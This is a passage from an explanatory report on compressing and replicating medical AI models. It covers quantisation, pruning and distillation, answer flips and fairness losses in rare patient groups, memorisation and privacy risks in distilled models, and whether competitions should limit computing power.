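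Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026), in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, compressed four models to 4 bits, including the intermediate results that most methods leave at higher precision. Average accuracy on three sets of medical questions went from 36.91% to 36.96%, but the compressed models chose the same answer as the originals only 68% of the time. Their explanations also got worse. When given its own explanation with the answer removed, a compressed model recovered that answer 76% of the time, down from 89% for the originals. Adjusting the compression to preserve the original models' reasoning raised agreement to 80% but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

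These models were often wrong and probably often unsure, which makes their answers easy to change. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation did the most damage where the original model already had low confidence. Quantising a model that is right 95% of the time should change fewer answers, but the changes are likely to affect the patients with the hardest cases.

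### Small models built for medicine

A team can also start with a small model. *MedPsy* (2026) presents an open medical model with 4 billion weights that averages 70.5% on seven multiple-choice tests, slightly above MedGemma-27B (70.0%) and Meditron3-70B (69.6%). The lead is too small to matter, and the larger models score higher on some of the tests, but matching their average at a fraction of the size is an achievement. The result may not carry over to patients' records, which are longer and messier than exam questions.

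*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) usefully separates the effect of medical training from that of size by comparing a 4-billion-parameter medical model with two general models, one of the same size and one with 12 billion parameters. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tests models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

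*Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025) used large commercial models and medical dictionaries as teachers to label the drugs, diseases and symptoms in clinical notes, then trained student models on those labels. The students were about 1,000 times smaller than modern language models. For diseases, the student scored an F1 (which combines missed items and false alarms) of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for its teacher. A similar small model trained on human labels scored 0.89, so the teacher's labels saved human effort but were not as good.

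The most useful small model for replication may be one whose training method is fully published. *MedLLM* (2026) describes an open medical model with 0.1 billion weights and releases its whole training pipeline. By the rule above, training a model of that size on 2 billion tokens would take less than an hour, so a student could repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

Wearable and bedside devices have even tighter limits. A heart-rhythm model with a million weights takes about 1 MB at 8 bits, small enough for many cheap chips. The compressed model is the one used in patient care, so its developers should publish its accuracy and outsiders should test it. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) compresses a skin-disease classifier for a type of programmable chip, and compares results for lighter and darker skin as well as overall accuracy and efficiency.

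### Small patient groups can lose the most

Pruning tends to harm the diagnosis of rare diseases first. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) reports that chest X-ray models could lose up to 60% of their weights before overall performance fell, but that performance on rare diseases fell earlier and more severely. The study used only the simplest pruning method, which removes the smallest weights.

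Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on chest X-ray and skin lesion models, removing up to 95% of the weights. The rarest finding in the X-ray training set appeared in 88 images, while 44,625 showed nothing abnormal. With all four methods, performance generally declined sooner on rarer conditions as the team removed more weights. SNIP preserved performance best, but its models were retrained after pruning, unlike those pruned by removing the smallest weights, so retraining may explain much of its advantage.

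Quantisation can do similar damage. Woergaard and Selvan compressed a small skin-lesion model, DeiT-Tiny, to 4 bits. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 81.3% to 81.4%, but the gap between the best and worst groups by recorded sex grew from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points. The accuracy of another small model, TinyViT, fell from 56.3% to 3.0% on a different set of skin photographs. Giving more bits to the weights that mattered most to each group, and retraining briefly, recovered most of that loss. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons in language models that found pruning riskier than quantisation, so quantisation is normally the safer choice for replication.

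### What a match proves

| What the outsider runs | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A quantised copy of the original weights | The reported accuracy, within a tolerance | Whether the developers trained the model as they described |
| A student distilled from the original | A small model can learn the task | Whether the original training claim is true |
| Low-rank fine-tuning of the same starting model | The fine-tuning stage, if the developers also used LoRA | All the earlier training |
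| A scaled-down training run | The recipe works at that size | Whether it works at full size |

A successful replication with a quantised copy is easier to interpret than a failed one. If a paper reports 95.3% on 1,664 questions, chance alone gives a margin of about one percentage point either way. A copy that scores 95% on the same questions supports the claim, but a score of 92%, which Llama-3.1-70B got at 4 bits, could mean either that the claim is wrong or that compression lowered the score. The replicator can find out which by renting a larger machine for a few hours and running the original model on a random sample of the same questions.

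A distilled student model can match its teacher by copying the teacher's flaws. A student trained on the inputs and scores of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, would probably have learned to treat an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis. Close agreement between the two models would then show that the student had copied the label leakage, not that either model could predict sepsis early.

Scaled-down training is best for testing comparisons. Suppose a developer claims that adding clinical notes to the training text makes a 70-billion-weight model better at diagnosis. An outsider could train 1-billion-weight models with and without the notes, using three random seeds for each, in about three weeks on one processor. If the notes helped at several small sizes and the benefit held steady or grew as the models got larger, the claim would be more believable. If the notes did not help, they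 might still help at full size. In either case, the small models would not reproduce the original accuracy figure.

### Measuring agreement patient by patient

A replicator should compare the two models on each patient, since models with equal accuracy can still disagree on many patients. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) recommends counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. If 60 of 1,000 patients' answers change in each direction, accuracy stays the same although 12% of the answers have changed. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts the two directions separately, which matters in medicine because finding one patient's cancer does not make up for newly missing another's. Neither count includes a change from one wrong diagnosis to another, so the replicator should also report every change in the model's top choice.

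Compression can change a model's probabilities without changing its top choice. Total variation measures this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no prediction, it equals the size of the change in predicted risk, so a change from 30% to 38% gives 0.08. Developers of compressed models more often report KL divergence, which has the same form as the distillation loss without the temperature.

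*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared KL divergence and total variation on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of top choices that changed was close to the total variation, with a typical ratio of 1.05. When two copies from different models and test texts differed noticeably in how many choices had changed, using KL divergence to judge which was more faithful gave the wrong answer in 11% of comparisons, compared with 1% for total variation. The choices were individual words or parts of words, so the ratio may not hold for whole diagnoses, but total variation is still easier to interpret.

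A reasonable test of agreement would have five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, decide how much disagreement is acceptable, with a stricter limit for dangerous errors.
2. Run the original model twice with different technical settings, such as the number of patients it processes at once. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) uses reruns of this kind to find out how many answers change with no compression at all.
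3. Run both models on the same patients and report accuracy, calibration, newly right and newly wrong answers, and total variation. For an alert, also report how many patients cross the threshold.
4. Repeat the comparison for each important group, including rare diseases, and give the number of patients and the uncertainty.
5. Have a clinician read the records of patients with newly wrong answers, starting with the most serious cases.

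The fourth step will often show that the test is too small. If none of 19 emergency patients gets a different answer, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 17%, using the same interval method as *Sirius-Tiamat*. With 200 patients and no changes, the upper limit is about 2%. A replicator who cannot find enough patients with a rare disease should report that agreement for those patients is unknown.

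### Does distillation protect patients or copy their data?

A student model might memorise less because it has fewer weights and learns from the teacher's probabilities. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this on a million passages of web text in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher, with 12 billion weights, had memorised 0.33% of the passages. A 1.4-billion-weight model trained in the ordinary way had memorised 0.17%, and a distilled student of the same size had memorised 0.07%.

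Ordinary training pushes a small model to reproduce even passages it predicts poorly, while distillation lets its predictions stay uncertain. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student memorised only 18. Hard distillation led to the same overall memorisation rate, but the student memorised 50 such passages, about 2.7 times as many. Outsiders are also most likely to use hard distillation, because it needs only the teacher's written answers, which may be all that a hosted model shows them.

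The results are encouraging, but the passages were not patient records, and memorising even 0.07% of a hospital's notes could expose someone. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that neither teacher nor student models were consistently more vulnerable to attackers trying to tell which records were in the training data. The student was more exposed in seven of the ten cases with a clear difference. A hospital should therefore test a distilled model for leaks before releasing it, as it would the original. Quantising a model doesn't guarantee privacy, since the copy keeps most of what the weights encode.

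Owners object to distillation because it lets a rival get much of the benefit of their work for the price of the queries. Their worry has some basis, since the disease-extraction student slightly outscored its teacher. Commercial terms often forbid customers from training a competing model on the answers, but an owner cannot easily tell whether queries come from a replicator or a rival. A contract could allow distillation only for checking and forbid release of the student, but running the original model through the same interface would usually be a better test of the original model's accuracy.

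Similarly, if organisations that hold patient data restrict a model because it can generate patients' records, they should also restrict any student model that can do the same. Otherwise, anyone with access to the original could get around the restriction by distilling it.

### Should public competitions limit computing power?

Clifford argues that the limits on computing time in the PhysioNet Challenges produce better science as well as fairer contests. A team that relies on raw computing power may win without learning why its method works, which leaves others little to build on. Large networks can also exploit meaningless differences between datasets. For example, mains electricity leaves a trace at 50 hertz in some countries and 60 in others, so a model could use it to recognise where a recording was made and guess the diagnosis from that. Older signal-processing methods need less data,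 run faster and are easier to understand.

He also objects to the environmental impact, citing an estimate of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He would rather see more work on very small models that run on local devices, which could keep data private and help health workers in remote places. In his view, nobody has yet shown that first training a model on huge collections of heart tracings gives much better results than training a suitable model directly on the task.

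The main objection is that some abilities appear only in large models. In the Finnish test, models from one family scored 50% with 7 billion weights, 93% with 32 billion and 95% with 70 billion. Zhan and colleagues found that going beyond 14 billion weights brought little improvement in recognising disease names and classifying cancer research papers, but performance in finding drug interactions and answering exam questions kept improving with size. Clifford himself expects large models to continue because they are "just too useful".

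Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the task. If a model must get ten steps right in a row, improving its success rate at each step from 80% to 95% raises its overall success rate from 11% to 60%. A test that scores only the final answer would make steady progress look sudden, so a scaled-down replication should score the steps as well. The model size needed for a task also changes as training improves. Qwen3-4B reached 91% on the Finnish records, while an older model with twice as many weights reached 80%.

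A limit on computing therefore makes sense for a competition seeking new methods, especially for electrocardiograms and other signals that small models handle well. Such a competition cannot settle claims about what only a large model can do, because outsiders testing those claims need the large model's weights or access to a hosted copy, and enough computing time to run it.
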